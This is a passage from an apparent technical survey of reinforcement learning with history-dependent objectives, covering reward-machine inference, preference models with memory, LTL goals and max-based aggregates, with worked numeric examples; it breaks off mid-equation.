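A designer who can't write a reward machine may still be able to reward the agent when it does well, compare recordings of its behaviour, or describe the task in a sentence. Researchers have developed ways to recover a history-dependent reward from each of these kinds of input.

### The smallest machine that fits

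Suppose the coffee robot can detect events and receives rewards, but doesn't know the rule behind them. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent guess a reward machine and correct it whenever it turns out to be wrong:

1. Run an episode of Q-learning with the current machine, and record the events and rewards.
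2. Compare these rewards with the ones the machine gives for the same events. If they match, go back to step 1.
3. If they differ, store the episode as a counterexample and find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode.
4. Continue learning with the new machine.

In step 3, the algorithm tries machines with one state, then two, and so on. For each size, it writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine of that size fits. A SAT solver then either finds a solution, which describes such a machine, or proves that none exists.

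In the five-step run from the previous section, the robot visits the office, then the coffee room, then the office again, and earns a reward only at the end. A machine with one state can't fit this run, because it would give both office visits the same reward. A machine with two states can, but the solver may return one that rewards the second visit to the office, with or without coffee. If the robot then visits the office twice without coffee, it earns nothing, and this run is a counterexample. The next machine may also be wrong, for example by treating a second visit to the coffee room as losing the coffee, and the robot corrects it in the same way.

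The machine has to be small because one with separate states for every stored episode would also fit those episodes but predict nothing about new ones. Choosing the smallest machine also guarantees that the algorithm rejects only finitely many machines, because it never returns to one it has rejected and only finitely many structures are no larger than the true one.

Xu and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if episodes last at least 2^(n+1) · (k+1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of environment states and k the number of machine states. This minimum is 63 steps for three locations and three machine states, but over 10^33 for an office grid with 108 cells. In their office experiments, however, episodes of 1,000 steps were enough.

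Finding the smallest machine is also hard, since deciding whether a machine of a given size fits is NP-complete. So Xu and colleagues used a faster method in their experiments. It starts with a tree of all the stored episodes and merges states as long as the result still fits them. This method may miss the smallest machine, so the convergence proof no longer applies, but the agent learned to do the office tasks optimally within 150,000 steps. Q-learning given a list of the events seen so far reached only 60% of the best reward in 200,000 steps. In a driving task, the inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards in every run the car could make.

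### Noisy rewards

Exact fitting fails if the rewards are noisy. Suppose a robot's delivery earns 0.95 one day and 1.04 the next, after identical events. A reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same events, so no machine fits both runs. If the events differ slightly, perhaps because the robot took an extra step, some machine does fit, but only with extra states that fit the noise.

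*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets each transition of the machine give a random reward. The expected return depends only on the average reward for each transition, so the algorithm doesn't need to learn the full distributions. It does need a limit ε on how far a reward can be from its average. A machine fits a run if every observed reward is within ε of the machine's average for that transition. With ε = 0.1, an average of 1 fits both deliveries.

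When a run doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, a constraint solver finds the smallest new machine that fits all the counterexamples. The algorithm then re-estimates the averages from the recorded rewards.

Corazza and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to an optimal policy, provided the noise doesn't hide real differences. Suppose one transition gives a reward between 0 and 1, and another gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2. Then ε is 0.5, and an average of 0.5 fits both transitions, although the second's true average is 0.15, so the algorithm may fail to distinguish them.

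They compared their algorithm with the exact method and with a simpler repair, which replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards. In a mining task with fluctuating ore prices, the new algorithm learned fastest, while the exact method built larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, the condition of the field changed at random, so the same run seldom happened twice. The simpler repair stalled because it needed five copies of each run, but the new algorithm learned the optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well. Both environments are small. The paper dates from October 2025, but Corazza and colleagues published a shorter version in 2022.

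### Unreliable event detectors

Errors in detecting events can also make it impossible to fit a reward machine exactly. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives the example of a robot that must deliver coffee without hitting an obstacle. If the robot mistakes a harmless cell for an obstacle, it records "coffee, obstacle, office" for a successful delivery. It records the same events when it really hits an obstacle and receives no reward, so no reward machine fits both runs.

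*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) treats each detection as evidence. Suppose 2 of the 108 cells in an office contain coffee machines, and the robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is present is only 65%, because the sensor can give a false alarm in any of the other 106 cells. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and bases its actions on these probabilities.

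To learn the machine, the algorithm draws ten plausible event sequences from each recorded run. It then searches for a small machine that explains most of them, giving more weight to sequences it draws often. It learns a new machine when the current one predicts too poorly how runs end. This requires the agent to observe with certainty whether each run succeeded, failed or stopped early.

In most of the office tasks, this agent eventually did about as well as one that had the correct machine from the start. An older method that treats its sensor readings as correct did well until noise was added, then did much worse. With 80% reliable detections, the new agent's performance began to fall when it had to visit four locations in order, and collapsed at five. If each event has an 80% chance of correct detection, all five are correct in only about a third of successful runs, which leaves few clean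 examples to learn from.

When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, false alarms gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was finished, which could end the run too early. With the learned machine, this probability rose more slowly. A machine learned from noisy sensors may therefore perform well without describing the task accurately.

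*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine from the behaviour of an agent that already does the task well, without using an event detector or rewards. If the agent turns left in the hallway after one history and right after another, the two histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver searches for a machine and a labelling function that satisfy all such constraints.

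Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to n·u² steps are enough, where n is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For three environment states and two machine states, this is 12 steps. The method needs the agent's action probabilities after each of these histories, which in practice means estimating them from many demonstrations. It also can't distinguish machines that lead to the same behaviour.

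### Recurrent networks as memory

The agent can also use a recurrent neural network instead of a machine. The network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it after each observation. Training determines what the numbers represent, so the designer doesn't have to choose a set of events or a maximum number of states. However, it is hard to tell what information about the past the numbers hold.

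Parac and colleagues tested an agent like this, giving it the same noisy event probabilities as the others. It never reliably solved any of their three office tasks, even without noise. In a simulation with moving coloured balls, it was slower to learn to touch three balls in order, and it made no progress with four. The agents with machines also received extra rewards for partial progress, but Parac and colleagues' method also solved the coffee task without these rewards.

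A recurrent network can learn what to remember only if the rewards provide a training signal for it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using five kinds of memory network. In one task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the networks succeeded in 14–20% of episodes.

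A bonus for visiting new places raised the success rate to 56% for RetNet and 63% for GatedDeltaNet, two newer types of network, but left the older GRU and LSTM below 20%. Without the bonus, a reward for each step forward along the path raised RetNet to 75% and GatedDeltaNet to 67%. A similarly frequent reward for re-entering familiar cells left all five networks at 7% or less. So rewards helped when they depended on what the agent needed to remember, but making them frequent was not enough.

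The results were different when the agent only had to find and remember a single cue. GRU and LSTM did no better than chance (50%) without the bonus, but reached 92% and 98% with it. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse order. The bonus made almost no difference there, since exploring couldn't reveal anything more.

Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that a reward machine for the invisible path needs only one state, because reaching the goal always earns 1. The agent needs memory to find its way, but not to work out its reward, so inferring the smallest reward machine would not help it remember the path. Memory for the reward can be quite different from memory for the environment, and an agent may need both. The study tested no agents with explicit machines, so it doesn't show which kind of memory works better when the reward itself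 depends on history.

### What a sum of step rewards assumes

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to put a number on either. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to learn a reward. Their model gives each step a reward R(s,a) and adds up the rewards in each of two short clips to get totals G₁ and G₂. It then predicts that a person prefers the first clip with probability

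exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

Training adjusts R until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. But the model assumes that the reward is Markov and that people add it up, and some preferences don't fit these assumptions.

Suppose someone who wants coffee delivered watches three clips of the robot, each starting and ending in the hallway. In the first, the robot visits the coffee room and then the office. In the second, it visits the office and then the coffee room. In the third, it visits the coffee room twice. The person prefers the first clip to the other two.

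The first two clips contain exactly the same four moves in a different order. Their totals are therefore equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice, whatever R is. Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Let A be the value of a trip to the coffee room and back, and B the value of a trip to the office and back. The clips are then worth:

- coffee room, then office: A + γ²B
- office, then coffee room: B + γ²A
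- coffee room twice: A + γ²A

The first clip beats the second only if A is greater than B, but it beats the third only if B is greater than A. No reward on locations and moves can fit both choices, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The history dependence may also come from the person rather than the task. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) mentions the peak-end rule, a tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If people judge clips this way, a sum of step rewards can misrepresent their judgments even when the state includes everything relevant to the task.

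### Preference models with memory

Early and colleagues let the reward for each step depend on a hidden memory h, which a recurrent network updates as it goes through the run:

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

The objective is still a sum of rewards, but this is no longer much of a restriction, because history-dependent rewards can add up to any score for the whole run.

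The model learns from runs that have an overall score but no record of how much each step contributed. This is multiple-instance learning, where only groups of items have labels and the model must work out the labels of the individual items. In one of the five tasks, a treasure adds to the score only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the preferred model with memory.

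The agent then receives both the learned rewards and the learned memory, so it can tell whether it has the key. In two of the tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents given the true reward and true hidden information. But a program generated all the scores. Early and colleagues imitated human error only by swapping some labels, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) uses real human preferences between pairs of clips. Its model, a transformer, gives each step a reward r_t that can depend on the history and a weight w_t for the step's importance. It compares clips by the weighted sum Σ w_t·r_t, so one critical event can count for more than many ordinary steps. Agents trained with the learned rewards solved complex navigation, locomotion and robot manipulation tasks.

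### Scoring a whole response

The usual way to learn from human comparisons of two language model answers is to train a reward model that scores each complete answer. This score can depend on every word and the order of the words, but it is still formally a Markov reward. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward is 0 until the answer ends, and then it is the score of the full text. It depends only on the latest transition because the last state contains the whole text.

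This is state augmentation with the entire history. It solves the problem with the order of events, because a score for complete texts can rank "coffee, then office" above "office, then coffee". However, with 50,000 possible tokens, texts of 20 tokens alone give about 10^94 states, so the Markov property doesn't show whether a short summary of the history would be enough. The method depends heavily on how well the reward model generalises to texts it has never seen.

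The state also leaves out anything that isn't in the text, such as what the user did with the advice. The training objective still averages over answers, so a publisher who wants half of a model's stories to end happily has the same problem as the designer of the coin-flipping vacuum.

### Machines from a description

A language model can also write a reward machine from a description of the task, but the agent then needs to detect the events in that machine. According to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the ARM-FM system has a model write event detectors, which requires access to the environment's source code. Another system, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, learns to detect events from a large number of examples that people have labelled.

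Parac, Ardon and colleagues built RM-VLM, which uses a language model to propose a list of events and write a machine for each task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then looks for those events in recorded images. Over 12 tasks with 10 attempts each, 114 of the 120 generated machines were equivalent to machines written by experts, and the other 6 were malformed. When the language model received the experts' list of events, all 120 were correct. However, the commands were precise, such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box," so the language model had to translate them but didn't have to work out what someone with a vaguer request wanted.

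Parac, Ardon and colleagues then trained agents from recorded data, using the expert-written machines rather than the generated ones. These are some of the success rates, compared with the best of three methods without a reward machine:

| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct event labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit six objects in order of colour | 0% | 98% | 99% |
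| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Robot arm: put a cube in the drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| 3D rooms: pick up three boxes in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |
| 3D rooms: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

The closing task failed mostly because the vision-language model often misjudged whether the drawer and window were closed. In the 3D rooms, correct labels barely helped, so the remaining failures must have had other causes, such as the difficulty of learning from the recorded data.

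Keeping a probability for each machine state wasn't enough to handle the labelling errors. On the task of opening the drawer and window, an agent that used probabilities in roughly the way Parac, Nodari and colleagues do succeeded 49% of the time, less often than one that trusted every label (59%). The full method also used knowledge about the environment, such as the fact that a locked drawer can't be open, and succeeded 98% of the time.

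A separate test suggests why the reward machine helps. Parac, Ardon and colleagues asked the vision-language model to estimate an agent's progress on "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from individual images in random order. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.54 with the true order of the images, because a single image doesn't show whether the agent has already reached the triangle. Marking visited objects in yellow raised the correlation to 0.88. Splitting the run at the moment the agent reached the triangle, much as a reward machine would, raised it to 0.99.

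RM-VLM still needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate how often the vision-language model makes mistakes. Like any ordinary reward machine, it can't count past a fixed limit.

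## Temporal logic goals over unending behaviour

A reward machine can keep track of what has happened, but its rewards still go into a discounted sum. That suits delivering coffee, a task that ends, better than guarding a vault, where a robot should never break a vase and should keep returning to the vault. The guard robot's goal has no end point and no quantity to maximise, and each unending run either meets it or fails.

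Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such goals. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer systems. A formula starts from simple facts about each step, such as "vault" or "broken vase", which a labelling function supplies. It combines them with "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), and with four temporal operators:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
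- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

"Always avoid b" is G ¬b, and "eventually reach g" is F g. "Visit a again and again" is G F a, which means that at every step another visit to a is still to come. Reversing the operators changes the meaning, because F G a means that from some step on, a holds forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses F G up for the classic control task of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there.

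The agent tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This objective replaces the discounted sum but still averages over runs. An LTL formula also describes one run at a time, so it can't state that the guard should always be able to get back to its dock. That requires a branching-time logic.

### Finite and unending runs

If every run ends, LTL formulas are easy to express as reward machines. "Eventually" then means before the end of the run, and the coffee task is F(coffee and F office). A program can compile any such formula into a finite automaton, which reads the events and accepts or rejects the run when it ends. The automaton becomes a reward machine if it gives a reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of satisfying the formula. Brafman and colleagues (2018) and Camacho and colleagues (2019)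 developed this approach.

An unending run has no last step at which to accept or reject it. A Büchi automaton instead marks some of its states as accepting, and accepts a run if it visits them infinitely often. Two states are enough for each of the three example goals:

| Goal | How the automaton moves | Accepting state |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬b | From "safe" to "failed" at the first b, then stays there | Safe |
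| F g | From "waiting" to "done" at the first g, then stays there | Done |
| G F a | To "just saw a" whenever a holds, otherwise to "waiting" | Just saw a |

F G a ("eventually, a always holds") is harder, because no finite beginning of a run can show that a will never fail again. The usual solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can move to an accepting state at any point as a guess that a will hold from then on. If a fails after that, the automaton fails permanently. According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), a program can build such an automaton for any LTL formula.

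The next step is to form the product of the environment and the automaton, as with a reward machine. The agent chooses actions based on both the environment's state and the automaton's state, and the guess becomes an extra action that changes only the automaton's state. The agent can't take back a wrong guess during a run, but it can guess differently in the next one, as Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

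On the product, satisfying any formula means visiting accepting pairs infinitely often. Some stationary deterministic policy on the pairs maximises the probability of doing so. The remaining problem is to find a reward that leads a learning algorithm to that policy.

### Why a reward for each accepting visit fails

The goal requires only that visits to accepting pairs never stop, but the obvious reward, 1 for each visit, also depends on how frequent they are.

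Suppose option X accepts every 20 steps, starting with the first. Option Y either accepts at every step or never accepts, each with probability 0.5. X is better because it succeeds with probability 1. With a reward of 1 per acceptance and γ = 0.9, however, X has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9^20) = 1.14, and Y has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Raising γ doesn't help, because X averages a reward of 1/20 per step in the long run and Y averages 1/2, so Y's return approaches ten times X's as γ approaches 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with a policy that accepts every ten steps.

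They also found a flaw in an earlier scheme by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), which uses a different kind of automaton and several alternative reward functions. In their counterexample, a robot starts next to two safe cells and should settle in either one without ever entering a fourth, forbidden cell. It can move only by an action that takes it to one of two neighbouring cells at random. The best policy, moving once and then staying, always succeeds.

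But each reward function in the earlier scheme gives a reward in only one of the safe cells. A robot that lands in the other one moves on and may end up in the forbidden cell. If each move is equally likely to go either way, the robot reaches the rewarded cell with probability only 2/3.

### Two ways to repair the reward

Hahn and colleagues fix this by adding a final state to the product. After each accepting transition, the run jumps to that state with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of ever reaching it. A run that keeps making accepting transitions will eventually reach it, however rare those transitions are, so X scores 1 and Y scores 0.5.

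However, a run that would eventually fail may also jump to the final state if it accepts a few times first. With ζ = 0.9, a policy that accepts ten times and then never again scores 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, which is more than Y scores. With ζ = 0.99, it scores only 0.10.

Hahn and colleagues prove that any ζ above some threshold leads to the right policy. A value of ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ)N < g, where N is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term pattern, and g is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. If some policy succeeds with certainty, every ζ works in theory.

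In practice ζ may still have to be high. One of the 21 test environments offers a choice between two chains of states. The first accepts at every step but ends in failure, while the second accepts only at the end, where it succeeds forever. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally good after 20,000 episodes, and a policy that chose between them at random succeeded half the time. Once ζ was high enough, the agent chose the second chain and always succeeded.

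This repair also relies on undiscounted learning, which can get stuck. If Q-learning starts with every estimate at 1 and doesn't discount, nothing in a loop of states without rewards ever lowers the estimates. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this with two discount factors:

- At an accepting pair, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- At any other pair, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

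A run that accepts at every step then has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. To make rarer visits count almost as much, γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. Formally, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must approach 0 as γ approaches 1. The value of each policy then approaches its probability of success. These are the scores for the two options:

| Objective | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| *Probability of success* | *1* | *0.5* |
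| 1 per accepting visit, γ = 0.9 | 1.14 | 5 |
| 1 per accepting visit, γ = 0.99 | 5.49 | 50 |
| Hahn and colleagues: probability of reaching the final state | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues: γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| The same with both factors at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the two factors are equal, the scheme is the failed reward multiplied by a constant. If they differ, it is a Markov reward on the product, with a discount that varies between transitions, as Bowling and colleagues' axioms allow.

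Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on two small grids where the robot sometimes slips sideways. On the first, it learned to avoid the shortest route to a safe cell because that route had a 20% chance of taking it through a forbidden cell. On the second, it had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and tell an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this goal has 47 states and the product has 940 pairs. The robot learned to go to the charger if the baby was asleep and to the adult if the baby was awake.

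### Why no fixed amount of experience is enough

Both repairs work only beyond a threshold that depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore describes such schemes as proxies that match the LTL goal only in the limit, which they can't reach. This problem comes from the goals themselves, so a better reward doesn't remove it.

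Take the goal "always avoid b", where b is a broken vase. If the guard breaks a vase with probability ε at each step, it gets through n steps without an accident with probability (1 − ε)^n. The probability of avoiding accidents forever is therefore 1 if ε = 0 and 0 for any ε above 0. For example, with ε at one in a million, the guard has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps, but its chance of never breaking a vase is 0.

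With a discounted penalty of 1 per accident and γ = 0.9, the same ε lowers the expected return by only 0.00001. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly the best in the real one. Discounted sums are robust in this sense, unlike "always avoid b".

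Now suppose the guard can choose between two patrol routes, one perfectly safe and the other with a tiny ε. Choosing the wrong route reduces its probability of success from 1 to 0, but the guard may take thousands of steps on each without an accident that would reveal which is safe. Alur and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to prove that no algorithm can have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for all goals of this kind. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound on the experience an agent needs before it has, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy. The bound may depend on the size of the environment, the goal and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown probabilities.

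Yang and colleagues show that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds, as with "a holds now and at the next step". Neither "eventually reach g" nor "always avoid b" meets this condition.

The proof uses two environments in which the agent waits in a start state. In the first, action 1 takes it to the goal with probability p at each step, and action 2 takes it to a dead end with the same probability. The second swaps the effects of the two actions. Until the agent has seen one of these moves, it can only guess which action is right. To choose correctly with 90% probability, it needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) tries. That is 1,609 tries if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million, so no number of tries is enough for every p.

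The same argument applies to every other formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such formula has one truth value if some repeating pattern of events continues forever, and the opposite value if that pattern switches to a certain other pattern, however late the switch. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two environments with these patterns, so that satisfying the formula means reaching the goal.

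They also ran several existing algorithms, including Bozkurt and colleagues', with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more and more samples for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

Agents can still learn such goals, as Hahn and colleagues' and Bozkurt and colleagues' agents did, but these results mean that no one can certify from experience alone that an agent has finished learning. Discounted rewards do allow a certificate, but only because they give little weight to the distant future, which is central to a goal that something always holds.

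### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues also prove that a designer cannot, in general, translate an LTL goal into a discounted reward without knowing the transition probabilities. This holds even for "eventually reach g" and "always avoid b", and even if the reward may depend on the whole history.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that gets it to its goal at once with probability 0.99 and otherwise destroys the robot. It can also wait at a door that opens with probability 0.01 at each step and leads straight to the goal. Waiting is better, because the door will open eventually. But with a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.99 and waiting only 0.09. Waiting wins only if γ is above about 0.9999. If the door opens with probability one in a million, γ must be within about 10⁻⁸ of 1.

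No other discounted reward avoids this. If the door never opens, the shortcut is the only way to the goal, so a correct reward must make its return clearly higher than that of waiting. If the door instead has a tiny chance of opening, waiting becomes the best policy, but its return hardly changes, because most of a discounted return comes from early steps, when the door is almost certainly still closed. The shortcut therefore still has the higher return.

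### Discounted logics and extra knowledge

One response is to change the goal. Yang and colleagues report that Littman and colleagues (2017) found an environment where an ordinary LTL goal was intractable to learn, then argued for a discounted variant of LTL. One way to discount "always avoid b" is to let the obligation expire with a small probability at each step.

If the obligation expires with probability 1% per step, it lasts about 100 steps on average. A guard with a one-in-a-million risk per step then succeeds with probability 0.9999, and one with a 1% risk per step succeeds about half the time. A tiny risk no longer turns certain success into certain failure, so a guard that can't tell which of two very safe routes is safer is only slightly less likely to succeed if it picks the wrong one. But a vase that breaks after the obligation expires doesn't count as a failure, and the designer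 has to choose the expiry rate, much as they would choose a discount factor.

Another response is to give the agent more information. If the designer of Yang and colleagues' two environments knew that p was at least 0.001, 1,609 tries would be enough. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for agents that know the smallest nonzero transition probability, or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Assuming such knowledge is reasonable for a board game with dice, but much less so for a guard robot, because the smallest probability may belong to an accident nobody has thought of. Ashok and colleagues (2019) instead have the agent report a bound on how far from optimal its policy might be after a given amount of time, although the bound may be too loose to be useful.

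### Translating LTL into average reward

A third response is to drop discounting and maximise the long-run average reward per step. For "always avoid b", a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step until the first b and 0 afterwards. The average is then 1 for a run without any b and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of always avoiding b.

The goal "visit a again and again" is harder to express. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the events works for it in every environment. When visits to a are far enough apart, such a machine gives almost the same average reward as if the visits had stopped. An agent may then prefer a 99% chance of frequent visits to a certainty of rare ones. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a machine that also reads the states and actions could work.

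Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that a reward machine can express ω-regular goals, including those written in LTL, as a long-run average reward. They first show that the machine needs memory, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives around forever just as a car that never visits does. A Markov reward therefore gives both cars the same long-run average, although only the first meets the goal.

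Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The translation works as follows:

1. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
2. Find sets of pairs where the agent can stay forever and keep accepting by taking one fixed action in each pair.
3. Pay 1 at every step while the agent is in one of these sets and takes the fixed actions.
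4. If it ever takes a different action there, pay 0 from then on.

Fixing the actions matters because the same states may also contain a loop that never accepts, and the agent could otherwise collect the reward by following it. Under this reward, the best version of X averages 1 and the best version of Y averages 0.5, however rarely X accepts.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition seen so far and computes the sets from that record. Discovering a new transition can also restart the rewards after a deviation. Keeping the record makes the machine's size grow exponentially with the number of possible transitions, since 20 transitions give over a million possible records.

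The translation preserves the optimal policies but not the ranking of the others. For example, if the fixed actions take the guard clockwise around the building, a guard that goes anticlockwise may also satisfy the formula but have an average reward of 0. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves that LTL and average reward can each express a task that the other can't.

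Le and colleagues' algorithm learns from the translated reward by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses γ = 1 − 1/k and allows an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy is optimal. This was the first proof that an agent can learn any LTL goal in the limit without extra knowledge, but the work included no experiments.

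### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

The product with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton is still the standard approach, according to *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026). Much of the newer work makes rewards more frequent by rewarding the agent for progress through the automaton. Other projects, such as *PlatoLTL* and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), aim for a single agent that can follow many formulas.

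In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn during one unbroken run. Most earlier methods regularly reset the environment to its start, which is awkward for a goal about unending behaviour and often impossible for a real robot. Without resets, one mistake can make a goal such as "always avoid b" unattainable. Kazemi and colleagues therefore consider only goals that no finite beginning can rule out, such as "visit a again and again".

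They also assume that the agent can reach any state of the environment from any other. If this is true of the product as well, options like Y are no longer a problem, because an agent that has stopped accepting can always go back and try again. But an ordinary automaton may have states it can't leave, so Kazemi and colleagues design a reward machine that keeps every part of the product reachable. In their experiments, the agent reliably learned optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed. When resets were allowed, its training times were competitive with those methods. The agent can also choose, among the policies that satisfy the formula, one that maximises a second, ordinary reward.

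In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) train an agent without rewards. They focus on "eventually reach g" because other LTL goals reduce to it. On the product, the agent needs to reach a pair from which it can succeed with certainty. The set of such pairs depends only on which transitions are possible.

Their algorithm guesses the lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities that a PAC guarantee requires. In stage k it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2^k and gathers enough experience for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, with an allowed error and a failure probability of 1/2^k each. If the smallest probability is really 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 on. Eventually the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error is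 optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies.

To find the best policy in each stage, the algorithm calculates lower and upper bounds on each state's probability of reaching the goal. In a loop that never reaches the goal, the upper bounds can stay at 1 because each state's bound is calculated from the next state's, much as in undiscounted Q-learning. The algorithm therefore merges such a loop into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

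On standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. But the stage after which every policy is optimal depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage.

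## Maximum, minimum and other aggregates in place of the sum

A chemist who uses reinforcement learning to search for a drug cares about the best molecule the agent finds, not the total quality of the molecules it tries. A route through a computer network is only as fast as its slowest link. In both cases each step has a sensible reward, but adding the rewards up gives the wrong goal.

Goals like these apply some function f to the rewards r₀, …, r_T of a single run, and the agent maximises the expected value of f. The function can be the maximum, the minimum, the final reward, the average, or the average divided by the standard deviation, which investors call the Sharpe ratio. (A utility function of the total return also fits this form, with the reward accumulated so far as its memory.)

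The final value and the average can be easy to express as a cumulative reward, but the maximum and minimum are harder. If the state indicates when a run is ending, the designer can give the final value as a reward at that point and 0 before it, without discounting. If every run has the same length, the average is the sum divided by that length.

### A maximum inside the Bellman equation

The obvious approach is to replace the plus sign in the Bellman equation with a maximum. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule

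Q(s, a) = max( r(s, a), γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ), averaged over the next state s′.

In a test on a grid of gold mines, ordinary Q-learning took a route with a total reward of 27.5, on which the best mine was worth 6. With the new rule, the agent took a route with a total of 26.8, on which the best mine was worth 9. The rule also outperformed the best earlier methods at designing molecules that chemists could make.

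Moves on the grid always succeed, but the rule can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent has already found a molecule with a score of 5 and has one experiment left. It can choose a sure 6, or a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble's expected maximum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which beats the sure 6. But under the rule, the last step is valued on its own, so the gamble is worth only 5 and an agent following the rule chooses the sure 6.

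That would be the right choice if the agent had received no reward yet, so the best action depends on the past. If chance decides whether the agent arrives with a reward of 5 or with none, every optimal policy needs memory, so no Markov reward on the original states expresses the goal.

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, show that under chance the rule's values are only a lower bound on the true expected maximum. Their repair adds the best reward so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, the best values satisfy

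v(s, y) = max over a of E[ v(s′, max(y, r)) ],

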